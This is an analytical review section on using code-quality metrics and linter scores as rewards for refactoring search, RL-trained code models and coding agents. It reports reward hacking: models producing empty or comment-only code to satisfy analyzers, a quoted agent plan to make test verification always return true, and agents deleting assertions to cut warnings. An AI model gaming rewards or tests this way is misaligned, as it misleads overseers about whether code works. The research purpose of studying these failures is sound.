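Mohan and Greer (2017), in *MultiRefactor*, tested how much a search could improve individual metrics. Their tool has 26 types of refactoring and 23 metrics. They used each metric alone as the fitness function for a genetic search, with five runs on each of five Java programs, and averaged the relative improvement.

The largest improvement, 60%, was in the share of program elements marked `final`, a Java keyword that prevents reassignment or overriding. The share marked both `static` and `final` came second, at 24%. A cohesion metric improved by 3.4% and a coupling metric by 1.1%. Three metrics that count classes, inheritance hierarchies and files did not improve.

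The keyword metrics changed so much because MultiRefactor can add or remove these keywords in a single step. Marking things `final` can be good practice, but it is a cosmetic edit. Mohan and Greer concluded that such metrics are more useful for driving a search, and grouped the four that had changed most into one objective. When a metric is used as a reward, large gains are at least as much a warning as a good sign. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues note that a metric that changes with almost every refactoring is probably easy for developers to exploit. A metric that never changes is no better as a reward, because an agent learns nothing from attempts that all score the same.

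### What engineers thought of the designs

None of these experiments tested whether people preferred the results. In *Search-based Refactoring*, Simons, Singer and White (2015) surveyed professional engineers, mainly through the Association of C and C++ Users and the British Computer Society. They received 50 responses and discarded one. Most respondents were very experienced.

Five experienced engineers had each drawn class diagrams for two systems, a cash machine and a cruise booking service, for a total of ten designs. Each respondent saw one design and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was understandable, reusable and flexible. Simons and colleagues compared these ratings with five metrics: the number of classes, the number of methods, the combined number of methods and attributes, direct coupling between classes, and a measure from earlier work on elegant design.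 The 15 correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against metrics than it may appear. With 49 responses, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and each design had only about five raters, who may have differed in how generously they scored. In the strongest correlation (p = 0.057), more coupling went with lower understandability, as expected. Three of the five metrics are simple counts, and the survey left out LCOM because a class diagram doesn't show which methods use which fields. The results therefore provide little evidence about cohesion metrics or QMOOD's weighted sums.

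When justifying their ratings for understandability, 22 engineers said they needed something the diagram lacked, such as the system's behavior, its requirements or the reasons for the design. For reusability, 24 said the answer depended on the problem, in effect on what the design would be reused for. More data would not remove this objection, because these metrics are computed only from the design's structure, which does not contain the missing information.

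Code-Imp's developers also tried a direct test. They deliberately wrote a small program that lacked cohesion, used the tool to raise its LSCC score, and asked industrial engineers which version was easier to write tests for. The developers thought the new design looked better, but the engineers' answers were inconclusive.

### Metrics and what developers said they were doing

Version histories are a larger source of human judgments. Developers sometimes write in a commit message that a change is meant to reduce complexity or improve cohesion, and researchers can check whether the matching metric changed.

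Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota, in *Improving Code*, collected 1,282 such commits from 986 Java systems and compared seven metrics before and after. Only one metric, the sum of the cyclomatic complexities of a class's methods, changed significantly, and the effect size was negligible. Among classes modified in commits that claimed to improve cohesion, only 26% had a better LCOM afterwards.

AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues (2019), in *Do Design Metrics Capture Developers Perception of Quality?*, obtained more favorable results. They selected 1,245 commits from 3,795 Java projects, keeping only those where two detection tools both found a refactoring and the commit message stated a quality aim. They measured only the files that the refactoring touched, which removes some unrelated changes.

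In commits meant to reduce complexity, five metrics improved: cyclomatic complexity, its sum over a class, the number of paths through the code, the depth of nesting, and "essential complexity", a measure of how unstructured the control flow is. LCOM improved in cohesion commits, and two of four coupling metrics improved in coupling commits. No metric improved significantly in commits whose stated aim was to improve polymorphism, encapsulation, abstraction or design size. One supposed complexity metric, which counts the methods available to a class, got significantly worse in the complexity commits because developers simplified classes by moving methods up to a parent.

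The evidence is much stronger for complexity than for the other metrics. AlOmar and colleagues state a significance threshold of 0.005 but accept results below 0.05. With 27 comparisons, one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The results for cohesion and coupling have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, so they would fail the 0.005 threshold, while four of the five complexity metrics would pass it.

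Some of the agreement on complexity may be circular. Pantiuchina and colleagues quote one message that gives the aim as "to reduce cyclomatic complexity", so that developer was working toward the metric itself. These studies also test only whether the metric moved when developers considered a change an improvement. Using the metric as a reward requires the converse, that a change is an improvement when the metric moves, and this already failed for the discount function.

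### Replies to the objections

One response to conflicting metrics was many-objective search, which keeps each goal separate instead of adding the metrics together. It looks for solutions that no other solution dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Mkaouer and others first tried this with 15 metrics as 15 goals. In *On the use of many quality attributes for software refactoring* (2015), Mkaouer, Kessentini and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit was unclear and that developers would struggle to choose among so many trade-offs. They cite an estimate that representing the best trade-offs well takes 62,500 solutions for four goals and about 1.7 billion for seven.

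Their revised version has eight goals: the six QMOOD attributes, design coherence, and as few refactorings as possible. On average it outperformed several earlier techniques on seven open-source programs and one industrial project. Separate goals prevent a large gain on one attribute from hiding a loss on another, which partly answers the conflict objection. The engineers' objection remains, because six of the eight goals are still weighted sums of structural metrics.

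MultiRefactor's test of the idea has the same limit. A single search with three goals took 71% less time than three separate searches, and its gains on each goal were not significantly worse. The combined search is therefore an efficient way to raise the metrics, but the test doesn't establish whether raising them improves the design.

Minimizing the number of refactorings discourages churn. Different sequences can reach the same quality score, and developers tend to prefer the one that changes their design least. But the count doesn't distinguish useful edits from pointless ones. A no-op submission also gets the best possible score on this goal, so in principle no other solution can dominate it.

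A stricter acceptance rule also reduces the number of edits, but the remaining edits can still worsen another cohesion metric. In a second experiment in the 2012 paper, Ó Cinnéide and colleagues accepted a refactoring only if it improved the chosen metric for at least one class and worsened it for none. Under this rule, the search made 33 refactorings to raise LSCC on JHotDraw, and TCC mostly rose too. When they instead used the version of TCC that counts inheritance, the search made 91 refactorings, and the matching version of LSCC mostly fell, with a correlation of −0.8.

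The remaining response was to involve developers. Simons and colleagues concluded that automated refactoring needs human input, and three years later Mohan and Greer's survey still listed developer feedback and industry trials as gaps in the research. A developer can contribute before the search, as in *An Approach to Prioritize Classes in a Multi-objective Software Maintenance Framework*, where Mohan and Greer extended MultiRefactor to favor chosen classes. Choosing classes focuses the search on part of the code but doesn't define a good result.

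Hemati Moghadam and Ó Cinnéide proposed giving developers a larger role. The tool would first search over simplified models of the design, which is much faster than editing the code, and offer the programmer several candidates. It would then refactor the real code toward the one the programmer chose. This reply comes closest to answering the engineers' objection, because the programmer knows the software's purpose and how it is likely to change. It also requires a new human decision for every program, which is practical for a tool that assists a developer but would take a great deal of human time for a reward that has to score thousands of attempts.

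## Linter scores as a reward in reinforcement learning

A linter can grade a short program in under a second without a human decision, so it can score every attempt in a training run. Its scores also have wider effects in reinforcement learning than in search-based refactoring, which changes one program to raise a metric. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so the coding patterns that the metric rewarded affect every program the model later writes.

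### A reward built from linter findings

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small language models this way. Their tool, codequal_analyzer, runs several existing Python analyzers along with some checks of their own, and looks for problems with maintainability, security, performance and reliability. Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity:

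| Severity | Informational | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

If W is the total weight of all the findings in a program, its quality score is

Q = 1 / (1 + W)

and the total reward is

R = 0.2·F + 0.3·B + 0.5·Q

where B is the share of tests that pass and F is a format score, which is 1 when the answer contains a single well-formed block of code. This is a weighted sum, and quality has the largest weight.

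The quality score Q drops steeply with the first few findings and then barely changes as more are added. One low-severity finding halves Q from 1 to 0.5, while an eleventh lowers it only from 0.091 to 0.083. This suits short new functions, where zero findings is a realistic goal, much better than it suits refactoring an old module. If the module has 40 low-severity findings and an agent removes five of them, Q rises from 0.024 to 0.028, which adds less than 0.002 to the reward.

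The maintainability problems that Robeyns and Aitchison list include high complexity, unused code, missing documentation, poor names and functions with too many arguments, but not duplicated code. In the discount example from the first section, moving each copied rule into its own helper would therefore score no worse than merging the three. Merging them might even score lower. A shared rule would have nine arguments if it took the price, the quantity, the membership flag and its six constants separately, and the linter Pylint allows five by default. An agent could avoid the finding by packing the constants into one object.

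For training data, Robeyns and Aitchison had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 200 Python problems, because the problems in standard benchmarks were too simple to show differences in quality. Each problem came with deliberately poor starter code, an ideal solution and tests. Some problem categories are close to refactoring, such as "extract function", "remove duplication" and "simplify conditionals". Each of the three models had a control run with the same setup but without the quality term.

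### From rewards to training

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the first section introduced. If a group of G attempts at a problem earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes every token in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep the changes small, training limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training can't single out the line that the linter flagged. Only averaging over many attempts can separate the habits that cause findings from those that don't.

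Under this formula, subtracting the same number from every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. In a plain weighted sum, scoring a refactoring by its improvement over the original code is therefore equivalent to using its raw linter score. The choice matters only when a gate gives failed attempts a fixed score.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward differences. Suppose eight attempts all pass every test, and four of them have one low-severity finding. The clean attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. They would get the same advantages if four had passed every test, four had failed them all, and all eight had equal quality scores. Once a model passes the tests reliably, linter findings alone determine the direction of training on that problem, however trivial they are.

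### Results for three models

Robeyns and Aitchison measured both scores on held-out problems at the end of training:

| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

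The quality score rose for all three models. Correctness rose for Qwen and barely changed for Llama, but for OLMo, the smallest, it fell 29%, from 0.305 to 0.217. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not degrade is therefore true of only two models. OLMo's gain in quality added about 0.037 to its reward (0.5 × 0.073), more than the 0.026 or so that its loss of correctness subtracted (0.3 × 0.088). The paper reports one result per model and no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise.

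To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions, one from each version of Qwen, unlabeled and in random order. The evaluators clicked on the one they thought was higher quality. They chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

This is much better evidence than a linter score, because the judges were people who did not know which model wrote the code. But it covers only what a reader notices in a short function. In the paper's main example, the control model's code imports a library it never uses, while the quality-trained model's code omits the import, adds type hints and handles an empty list first. These improvements are real but small. Nobody asked the evaluators to modify the code. The two solutions in a pair also did not have to behave identically, and Qwen's correctness improved the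 most of any model's, so part of the preference may reflect fewer bugs.

The quality-trained model's code also still had some flaws. One of its published solutions computes an MD5 hash of the input and never uses it, although the analyzer's list of problems includes both weak hashes and unused variables.

### The score of an empty answer

If a model returns an empty block of code that counts as well formatted, fails every test and produces no findings, its reward is 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70. A correct program with one medium-severity finding has Q = 1/3.5, or about 0.29, so its reward is lower, at 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. A correct program gets a higher reward than the empty block only if W is below 1.5, which allows one low-severity finding or two informational ones.

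This is arithmetic on the formula, not an observed result, since Robeyns and Aitchison report no empty answers. The table shows what GRPO would do with a group of four such attempts, first under the original reward and then with a gate that counts Q only if every test passes:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, no findings | 0.70 | −0.47 | 0.20 | −1.30 |
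| Passes half the tests, no findings | 0.85 | +1.50 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 0.64 | −1.22 | 0.64 | +0.71 |
| Correct, one low finding | 0.75 | +0.19 | 0.75 | +1.20 |

Under the original reward, training would most strongly encourage the tidy program that fails half its tests and most strongly discourage one of the two correct programs. The half-broken program is probably a more realistic danger than the empty one, because models often produce such code. With the gate, both correct programs score highest. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gate in Posterior-GRPO, a method that rewards a model's reasoning only when the resulting code runs correctly.

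A weighted sum doesn't necessarily lead to empty answers. Training starts from a model that writes real programs, and a correct program with no linter findings still earns the maximum of 1.0. If the model often reaches that score, training is unlikely to push it toward empty answers, which earn 0.70. The risk is greater when the model rarely solves the problem, because incorrect answers with no findings are then the best attempts in most groups. The fall in OLMo's correctness fits this explanation, though one small model is weak evidence.

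### Models that learned to write nothing

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for code in which an analyzer found no defects, and the model learned to produce empty code or only comments. They then developed REAL, which averages the share of tests passed with a quality score of 1 if the analyzer finds no defects and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1.

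For maintainability, the analyzer was MyPy, which checks the type annotations in Python code. Yao and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each part of the reward alone and with both, then tested them on 519 problems. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

| Model | Reward | Passed all tests | Passed MyPy | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
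| | tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality reward alone, the small model satisfied MyPy on 518 of the 519 problems but solved only 23. The large model lost only two or three points of correctness under the same reward, so a quality-only reward doesn't always destroy a model's ability to write working code. Perhaps the large model could add correct annotations so reliably that it gained no reward by giving up on solving the problem.

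The combined reward caused no collapse at either size, even though it is also a weighted sum. If an empty program counts as running, it would score 0.5, the same as a correct program with one type error. But the models trained on the combined reward wrote programs that were both clean and correct, and on these problems they passed at least as many tests as the models trained on tests alone.

It is unclear how much the models learned about maintainability. MyPy reports functions with missing type annotations, so adding annotations may explain much of the rise from 15.8% to 92.3%. Annotations help readers and tools, and training on tests alone did not teach the model to write them. But adding them is a cosmetic edit, and a 400-line function can pass MyPy as easily as a well-divided module.

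Kadam cites REAL and a 2026 study by Skopin and Kotelnikov as evidence that analyzer-only rewards push models toward short or empty code. Kadam's review also includes a case in which effectively empty output earned a perfect maintainability index and had no code smells. This happens because analyzers only deduct points, so shorter code has fewer chances to lose them.

A penalty can also fail because nothing ever triggers it. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) gave tests a weight of 0.6 and a clean report from Bandit, a security linter, a weight of 0.4. They tested four versions of a small model on 20 prompts each. Bandit found no problems in any output, even though the best version passed at least one test on only one prompt and another wrote valid Python for only three. The security term added 0.4 to every reward, so it could not separate good programs from bad ones in this test.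 Sijwali and Saha call the experiment a pilot, and 20 prompts are too few to rank the four versions.

They also gave partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something, since a model learns nothing from tests that it never passes. But this means a program that prints a single irrelevant word can outscore one that passes every test. The first gets 0.6 of the functional score, for a total of 0.76 if Bandit finds nothing, while the second totals 0.60 if it gets the worst security score.

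### Linter scores in place of tests

In one setting, the linter appeared to help correctness, which it has so far seemed to threaten. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, which write code by filling in masked tokens over many passes instead of from left to right. The training problems were so hard that almost no attempt passed the tests. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the test score with Pylint's overall score out of ten, computed only for code that parses.

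One of the models, DiffuCoder, then solved 67.1% of the problems on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, compared with 53.9% after training on tests. A problem counted as solved only if three separate samples all passed. On the harder LiveCodeBench the gain was much smaller, from 14.9% to 15.5%. The other model, Dream-Coder, changed by less than two points on every benchmark.

Pylint scores could plausibly improve results because some of the problems Pylint finds, such as undefined names, also cause failures, and because a graded score separates bad attempts from worse ones when they all fail. But the linter may have contributed little to the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a reward that checked only whether the answer contained any code, and DiffuCoder reached 65.2% on HumanEval with it. Training on the hard problems' test scores may simply have been a weak baseline.

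When Ouyang and colleagues added format, syntax and Pylint scores to the test score in DiffuCoder's reward, the model's LiveCodeBench result fell from 14.9% to 10.8%. The total reward rose during training, mainly because the model quickly learned to satisfy the format and syntax checks, but the test score stayed almost flat. The researchers evaluated the models on tests alone, so the experiment provides no evidence about maintainability.

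### Training on refactoring itself

Most of this research trains models to write new code. In an earlier paper, *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning*, Palit and Sharma (2024) trained models on one refactoring, extract method, which moves part of a Java method into a new method. They searched the histories of 1,618 repositories for commits in which developers had made this change, using RefactoringMiner, the refactoring detector that RefactorPlatform later used. They then trained small code models to imitate the developers' versions, and continued the training with reinforcement learning.

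The reward checked whether the new code was syntactically valid, whether it compiled, and whether RefactoringMiner detected an extracted method. Adding reinforcement learning raised the number of unit tests the CodeT5 model passed from 41 to 66 out of 122. The reward included no tests, so this gain was a side effect, probably of producing more code that compiled. Compiling is a weak check on behavior, and the model still failed 56 tests.

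Unlike a linter reward, the detector gives no credit for a no-op submission, because such a submission contains no extracted method. But it detects only whether an extraction took place, so moving an arbitrary run of lines into its own method earns the same credit as moving a sensible step. The models are far behind current agents, and the experiment is useful today mainly as an example of a reward that requires a structural edit but does not measure the edit's quality.

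Commercial laboratories also train models on refactoring. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent. One stated aim was to produce code that resembled human style and preferences for pull requests. That September it listed large-scale refactors among the training tasks for a successor, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI didn't describe the reward in either announcement, so it's unclear from them whether a linter, a learned reward model or something else represented those preferences.

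Kadam quotes a 2025 paper by the OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, which reports that an agent in a large training run planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". An agent that fools the tests this way can pass a test gate with code that is tidy but broken. Kadam adds that a solution written only for the tests' specific inputs can count as correct and still be unmaintainable.

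### Comparison with sampling at equal cost

Instead of training on linter scores, one can use best-of-n sampling from the untrained model, which takes less compute. Many studies omit this comparison, so when a technique makes several model calls, its measured gain reflects the extra attempts as well as the idea behind it. Kadam's re-evaluation of ten techniques gave each one the same number of calls.

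One of the ten is a direct test of a gated linter reward. Kadam trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed the tests and had no findings. The trained and untrained models then each drew four samples per problem, and the same ranker chose among them, discarding programs that failed the public tests and preferring those with fewer findings. Training was therefore the only difference between "best of four" and "trained" in this table:

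| Measure | 31B, one sample | 31B, best of four | 31B, trained | 26B, one sample | 26B, best of four | 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Model judge's score, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| HumanEval+ solved | 96.1% | 94.0% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
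| Recent contest problems solved | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.1% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

Sampling alone produced more than half of the total reduction in issues. Training cut the remaining issues by about a third. Training made little difference to the other measures of quality. The changes in cognitive complexity were within the margin of error for both models, and the judge's score clearly improved for only one. Human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

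The gate seems to have worked, since neither model collapsed into writing trivial code. Correctness on HumanEval+ rose for one model and fell for the other, and on contest problems newer than their training data the differences were too small to measure. The reward reliably removed the linter findings it penalized, but any wider benefit was too small to establish with the other measures.

The counts may overstate even that success, because Kadam counted issues with SonarQube, which runs its own analysis but also takes in reports from Pylint and two other tools that the sampling ranker uses. The issue count and the judge's score diverged more with the analyzer loop. Compared with best-of-four sampling, the loop removed another 7.5 to 10.5 issues per 1,000 lines for all four models in the main comparison, while the judge's score fell by 0.17 to 0.54 points.

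Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on one of the Gemma models. Compared with a single sample, 51 improved every measure of what they targeted. Compared with best-of-n sampling, only one was better on its main measure by more than the margin of error, and 22 were worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins. The comparison with best-of-n somewhat disadvantages the ten training techniques, because most of them made one call per problem while best-of-n made four. When Kadam reduced best-of-n to two calls, three of the ten had better point estimates on every target measure. Training also has a practical advantage that the number of calls doesn't reflect, because a team trains the model once but has to generate extra samples for every task.

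Side effects are harder to assess because few researchers look for them. Of the 124 studies of training in Kadam's review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the training was meant to improve. A linter reward might make code slower or harder to read without anyone noticing.

Linter rewards may also become less useful as models improve. Across the 13 models that Kadam tested, those that solved more contest problems tended to write code with fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (a correlation of −0.96). When most attempts at a problem have no linter findings, those attempts get the same quality score, so the scores give GRPO no basis for favoring the better-structured ones.

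## Agents refactoring with and without a code-health score

A quality score can also guide an agent while it works, without any training. How much the score helps depends on what agents do without one, and open-source projects now contain many examples of that.

### Refactoring in open-source projects

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) ran RefactoringMiner, a tool that detects refactorings, on 14,998 commits that coding agents had made to Java projects. They found 51,412 refactorings across 12,256 pull requests. Nearly 90% of the commits came from OpenAI's Codex, so the results mostly describe one agent.

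About a quarter of the commits contained a refactoring and had a message that suggested one. These commits held 63% of the refactorings. The other 37% were in commits whose messages didn't suggest any, so a reviewer may not look for them.

Horikawa and colleagues sorted the refactorings in the first group into three levels by what each one changed. A signature is the part of a function, class or field that other code relies on, such as its name and inputs.

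| Level | What changes | Examples | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | signatures only | rename a method, move a class, add a parameter | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | signatures and the code inside | extract a method, change a field's type | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | only the code inside | rename a variable, extract a variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The levels describe the scope of an edit rather than its value. Renaming a method is cosmetic but counts as high-level because it changes a signature, while extracting a method is structural but counts as medium-level.

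By this measure, agents refactor much as people do. Individual operations differ more: renaming variables made up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings and 3.3% of the humans'. The stated purposes differ too. A language model classified the agents' commits and assigned only 1.1% to removing duplication and 4.6% to reuse, compared with 13.7% and 12.9% in an earlier study of developers at Microsoft. It put more than half under "maintainability", a catch-all category that the two people who checked the labels disagreed about more than any other.

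The effect on metrics was small and came mainly from medium-level refactorings. These reduced class size by a median of about 15 lines and the summed cyclomatic complexity of a class's methods by a median of about 2. Low-level refactorings slightly raised the complexity of methods. The median change in the number of code smells was zero.

Even the reductions may overstate the improvement, because Horikawa and colleagues measured only the class the agent refactored, not the whole project. Extracting a subclass shortened the original class by a median of 87.5 lines, but much of that code presumably moved to the new class.

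In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) studied 438 pull requests from the same collection of agents' work. They used PyQu, a set of trained classifiers that predict from code metrics whether a commit improved each of five qualities. PyQu classified usability as improved in 36.5% of 747 commits, maintainability in 14.9% and modularity in 9.5%. It doesn't distinguish commits that made a quality worse from those that left it unchanged. Its maintainability label was also strongly associated with a drop in the number of lines, so commits may have received the label mainly because they shortened the code.

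Of 2,528 Python files, 24% ended with more issues flagged by the linter Pylint than before, and 20% ended with fewer. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the pull requests. Among the merged ones with usable Pylint results, 54% added at least one new issue, so a merge is weak evidence that the code got cleaner.

Almukhtar and colleagues also examined 100 cases from the commits that had removed the most Pylint and Bandit warnings. They identified 140 operations behind the removals, most commonly deleting code (42). Ten moved a method somewhere else, which can move the warning with it. The agent deleted an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false, in 16 operations, and replaced one with a check that stays active in production in only four. A linter count improves by the same amount whether the agent removes a safeguard or fixes a problem, though some of the deleted code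 was surely dead and some of the assertions redundant.

Cosmetic edits may also be common because people find them easy to accept. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (Schön, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) examined commits from 2023 that linked to a ChatGPT conversation, most of them from a single project. Developers accepted simple suggestions, such as renames, unchanged but often had to rework complex ones.

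### A complexity score in production at Meta

Meta directs an agent to structural problems by giving it a metric to improve. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RACER, which searches the company's code for problems such as unused functions, outdated calls and functions with high cyclomatic complexity, and creates a task for each one. To simplify a complex function, a coding agent rewrites and compiles it repeatedly until the complexity falls or the agent fails. Automatic checks and a second agent then screen the result, and an engineer decides whether to accept it.

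Splitting a function at any point lowers its complexity, so this loop could accept a bad split as readily as a good one. The engineer is the main safeguard. Of the RACER changes that entered the codebase, 35% had no human edits. That figure excludes changes that engineers rejected.

Mockus and colleagues also examined whether the refactored files became easier to work on. Meta estimates how long an engineer spends writing each change from activity in editors, terminals and other tools. The researchers compared this time before and after refactoring, both for files that RACER had refactored and for those that people had. They adjusted for the size of the change, the author's experience with the file, the programming language and how many other files depended on it. The time per change fell by about 18% for the files people had refactored and by about 22% for RACER's.

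This comes much closer to measuring maintainability than a complexity score does, because it measures later work. However, the comparison included no unrefactored files, so something unrelated, such as better tools, could explain most of both declines. RACER may also have chosen files that were easier to clean up. The safest conclusion is that its refactorings were about as useful as the human ones, but the comparison doesn't show how useful either were.

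### How CodeHealth scores a file

CodeHealth is a score from the Swedish company CodeScene. It rates a file from 1 to 10, with 10 the healthiest, by combining the code smells in the file and their severity. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, list the default thresholds, including these:

| Smell | When the tool reports it |
|---|---|
| Large Method | a function has 70 lines or more |
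| Complex Method | a function's cyclomatic complexity is 9 or more |
| Complex Conditional | one condition contains two or more logical operators |
| Deep, Nested Complexity | control structures are nested four or more levels deep |
| Bumpy Road Ahead | a function has two or more separate chunks of nested conditions |
| Code Duplication | functions share 10 or more lines that are at least 75% similar |
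| Excess Arguments | a function takes more than four arguments |
| Primitive Obsession | at least 30% of the values passed to functions are basic types, such as numbers |

The discount function from the first section counts as a Complex Method. Both structural solutions remove that smell, but each may introduce another. The three helpers are nearly identical and about ten lines long, so the tool would probably report duplication. It could not report the original three copies because they were inside one function, and it looks for duplication between functions. The shared rule removes the duplication but takes nine arguments, well over the limit of four. Which version scores higher depends on how heavily CodeHealth weighs each smell, but unlike a single complexity metric, it would detect a drawback in each solution.

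CodeHealth also has better support from other studies than most of the metrics in earlier sections. Hagatulah and colleagues cite studies, one of them covering 39 commercial codebases, in which files with low scores had more defects and took longer to change. Borg, who works for CodeScene, co-wrote all of these studies. They concern whether the score predicts problems in existing code. By Goodhart's law, the score may become a worse predictor once an agent has edited the code to raise it.

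### The paired experiment

Hagatulah and colleagues had one agent refactor each of 24,620 programs twice, starting from the original both times. The programs were single-file solutions to programming contest problems: 9,825 in C++, 9,795 in Java and 5,000 in Python. The agent was the open-source tool gptme using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor.

In the unguided run, the prompt told the agent to read the file, identify maintainability problems, fix them, and reread the result for any that remained. In the guided run, the agent followed the same loop but used CodeScene's tool to find the problems and check the new version. The tool returned each code smell with its location and severity, along with the file's score. The agent could not see the tests in either run.

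A refactoring counted as effective if the new program compiled, passed every test and had a higher CodeHealth score than the original. A submission that changes nothing therefore fails, and a pure rename should normally fail too, since none of the smells in the table depends on names. But the criterion ignores the size of the improvement, so a gain of a tenth of a point counts as much as a gain of three points.

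| Share of runs | C++ unguided | C++ guided | Java unguided | Java guided | Python unguided | Python guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 62.1% | 59.8% | 77.2% | 68.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| Raised the score | 30.6% | 69.6% | 46.9% | 81.8% | 43.0% | 77.2% |
| Effective (both) | 17.6% | 42.8% | 33.6% | 54.8% | 34.4% | 60.3% |
| Raised the score but failed | 13.0% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 27.0% | 8.6% | 16.9% |

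The last row is the second row minus the third. Guidance roughly doubled the share of runs that raised the CodeHealth score but broke the program. A reward based on CodeHealth alone would have credited all of those runs, which made up more than a quarter of the guided runs in C++ and Java.

The pass rate dropped for different reasons in different languages. In C++, 228 more files failed in the guided runs than in the unguided ones, but the server that connects the agent to CodeScene's tool crashed in 575 guided runs, and each crash counted as a failure. The crashes alone could therefore account for the drop. In Java, 841 more files failed and only 92 runs crashed this way, so the guided agent did break more programs.

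Many of the failures look avoidable. The prompts did not ask the agent to test its work, and in the seven sessions the researchers read closely, it tried to run the refactored program only once. Compile errors still made up about a quarter of the guided agent's failures in C++ and Java, and compiling the code before finishing would have caught all of them.

### From renaming to extracting

The guided agent also made different kinds of edits. RefactoringMiner cannot analyze C++, so these shares cover only the other two languages:

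| Share of refactorings | Java unguided | Java guided | Python unguided | Python guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | 30.9% | 19.6% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| Medium-level | 12.1% | 48.7% | 11.0% | 31.7% |
| Low-level | 57.0% | 31.8% | 69.6% | 49.2% |
| Extracted methods (medium) | 6.4% | 45.2% | 5.1% | 24.1% |
| Renamed variables (low) | 41.0% | 16.1% | 56.8% | 36.0% |

In Java, the guided agent extracted about 34,900 methods, up from 11,100 without guidance, and renamed about 12,400 variables, down from 70,800 (counts calculated by multiplying shares by totals). The larger share of extractions was therefore not due only to fewer renames, even though the guided agent made fewer than half as many Java refactorings overall. It also changed fewer lines in all three languages, with a median of 103 per file in Java against 139 without guidance, so its higher scores did not come from simply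 editing more.

Some of the shift may be due to the prompt. The guided prompt allowed only changes strictly necessary to fix the reported problems, which discourages stray renames. The unguided prompt had a looser version of this rule. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the instructions, the tool and its feedback together, so they can't separate the effect of CodeHealth from that of having any outside feedback.

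The unguided agent may also be an unusually weak baseline. Hagatulah and colleagues cite Horikawa and colleagues for the claim that superficial edits dominate agents' refactoring commits. The current version of that study supports a milder claim, that agents made slightly more low-level edits than people did. In the experiment, the unguided agent's share of such edits in Java was about twice as high as in real projects. This is probably partly because contest solutions have few classes and interfaces to reorganize, but agents in real projects may also rename less, which would leave less to correct.

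### Where the complexity went

CodeScene's tool counted the smells before and after refactoring. These are the results for Java:

| Smell | Original files | After unguided run | After guided run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Method | 2,018 | 925 | 78 |
| Complex Method | 11,414 | 10,462 | 5,876 |
| Complex Conditional | 10,825 | 7,960 | 4,246 |
| Deep, Nested Complexity | 5,635 | 4,883 | 2,410 |
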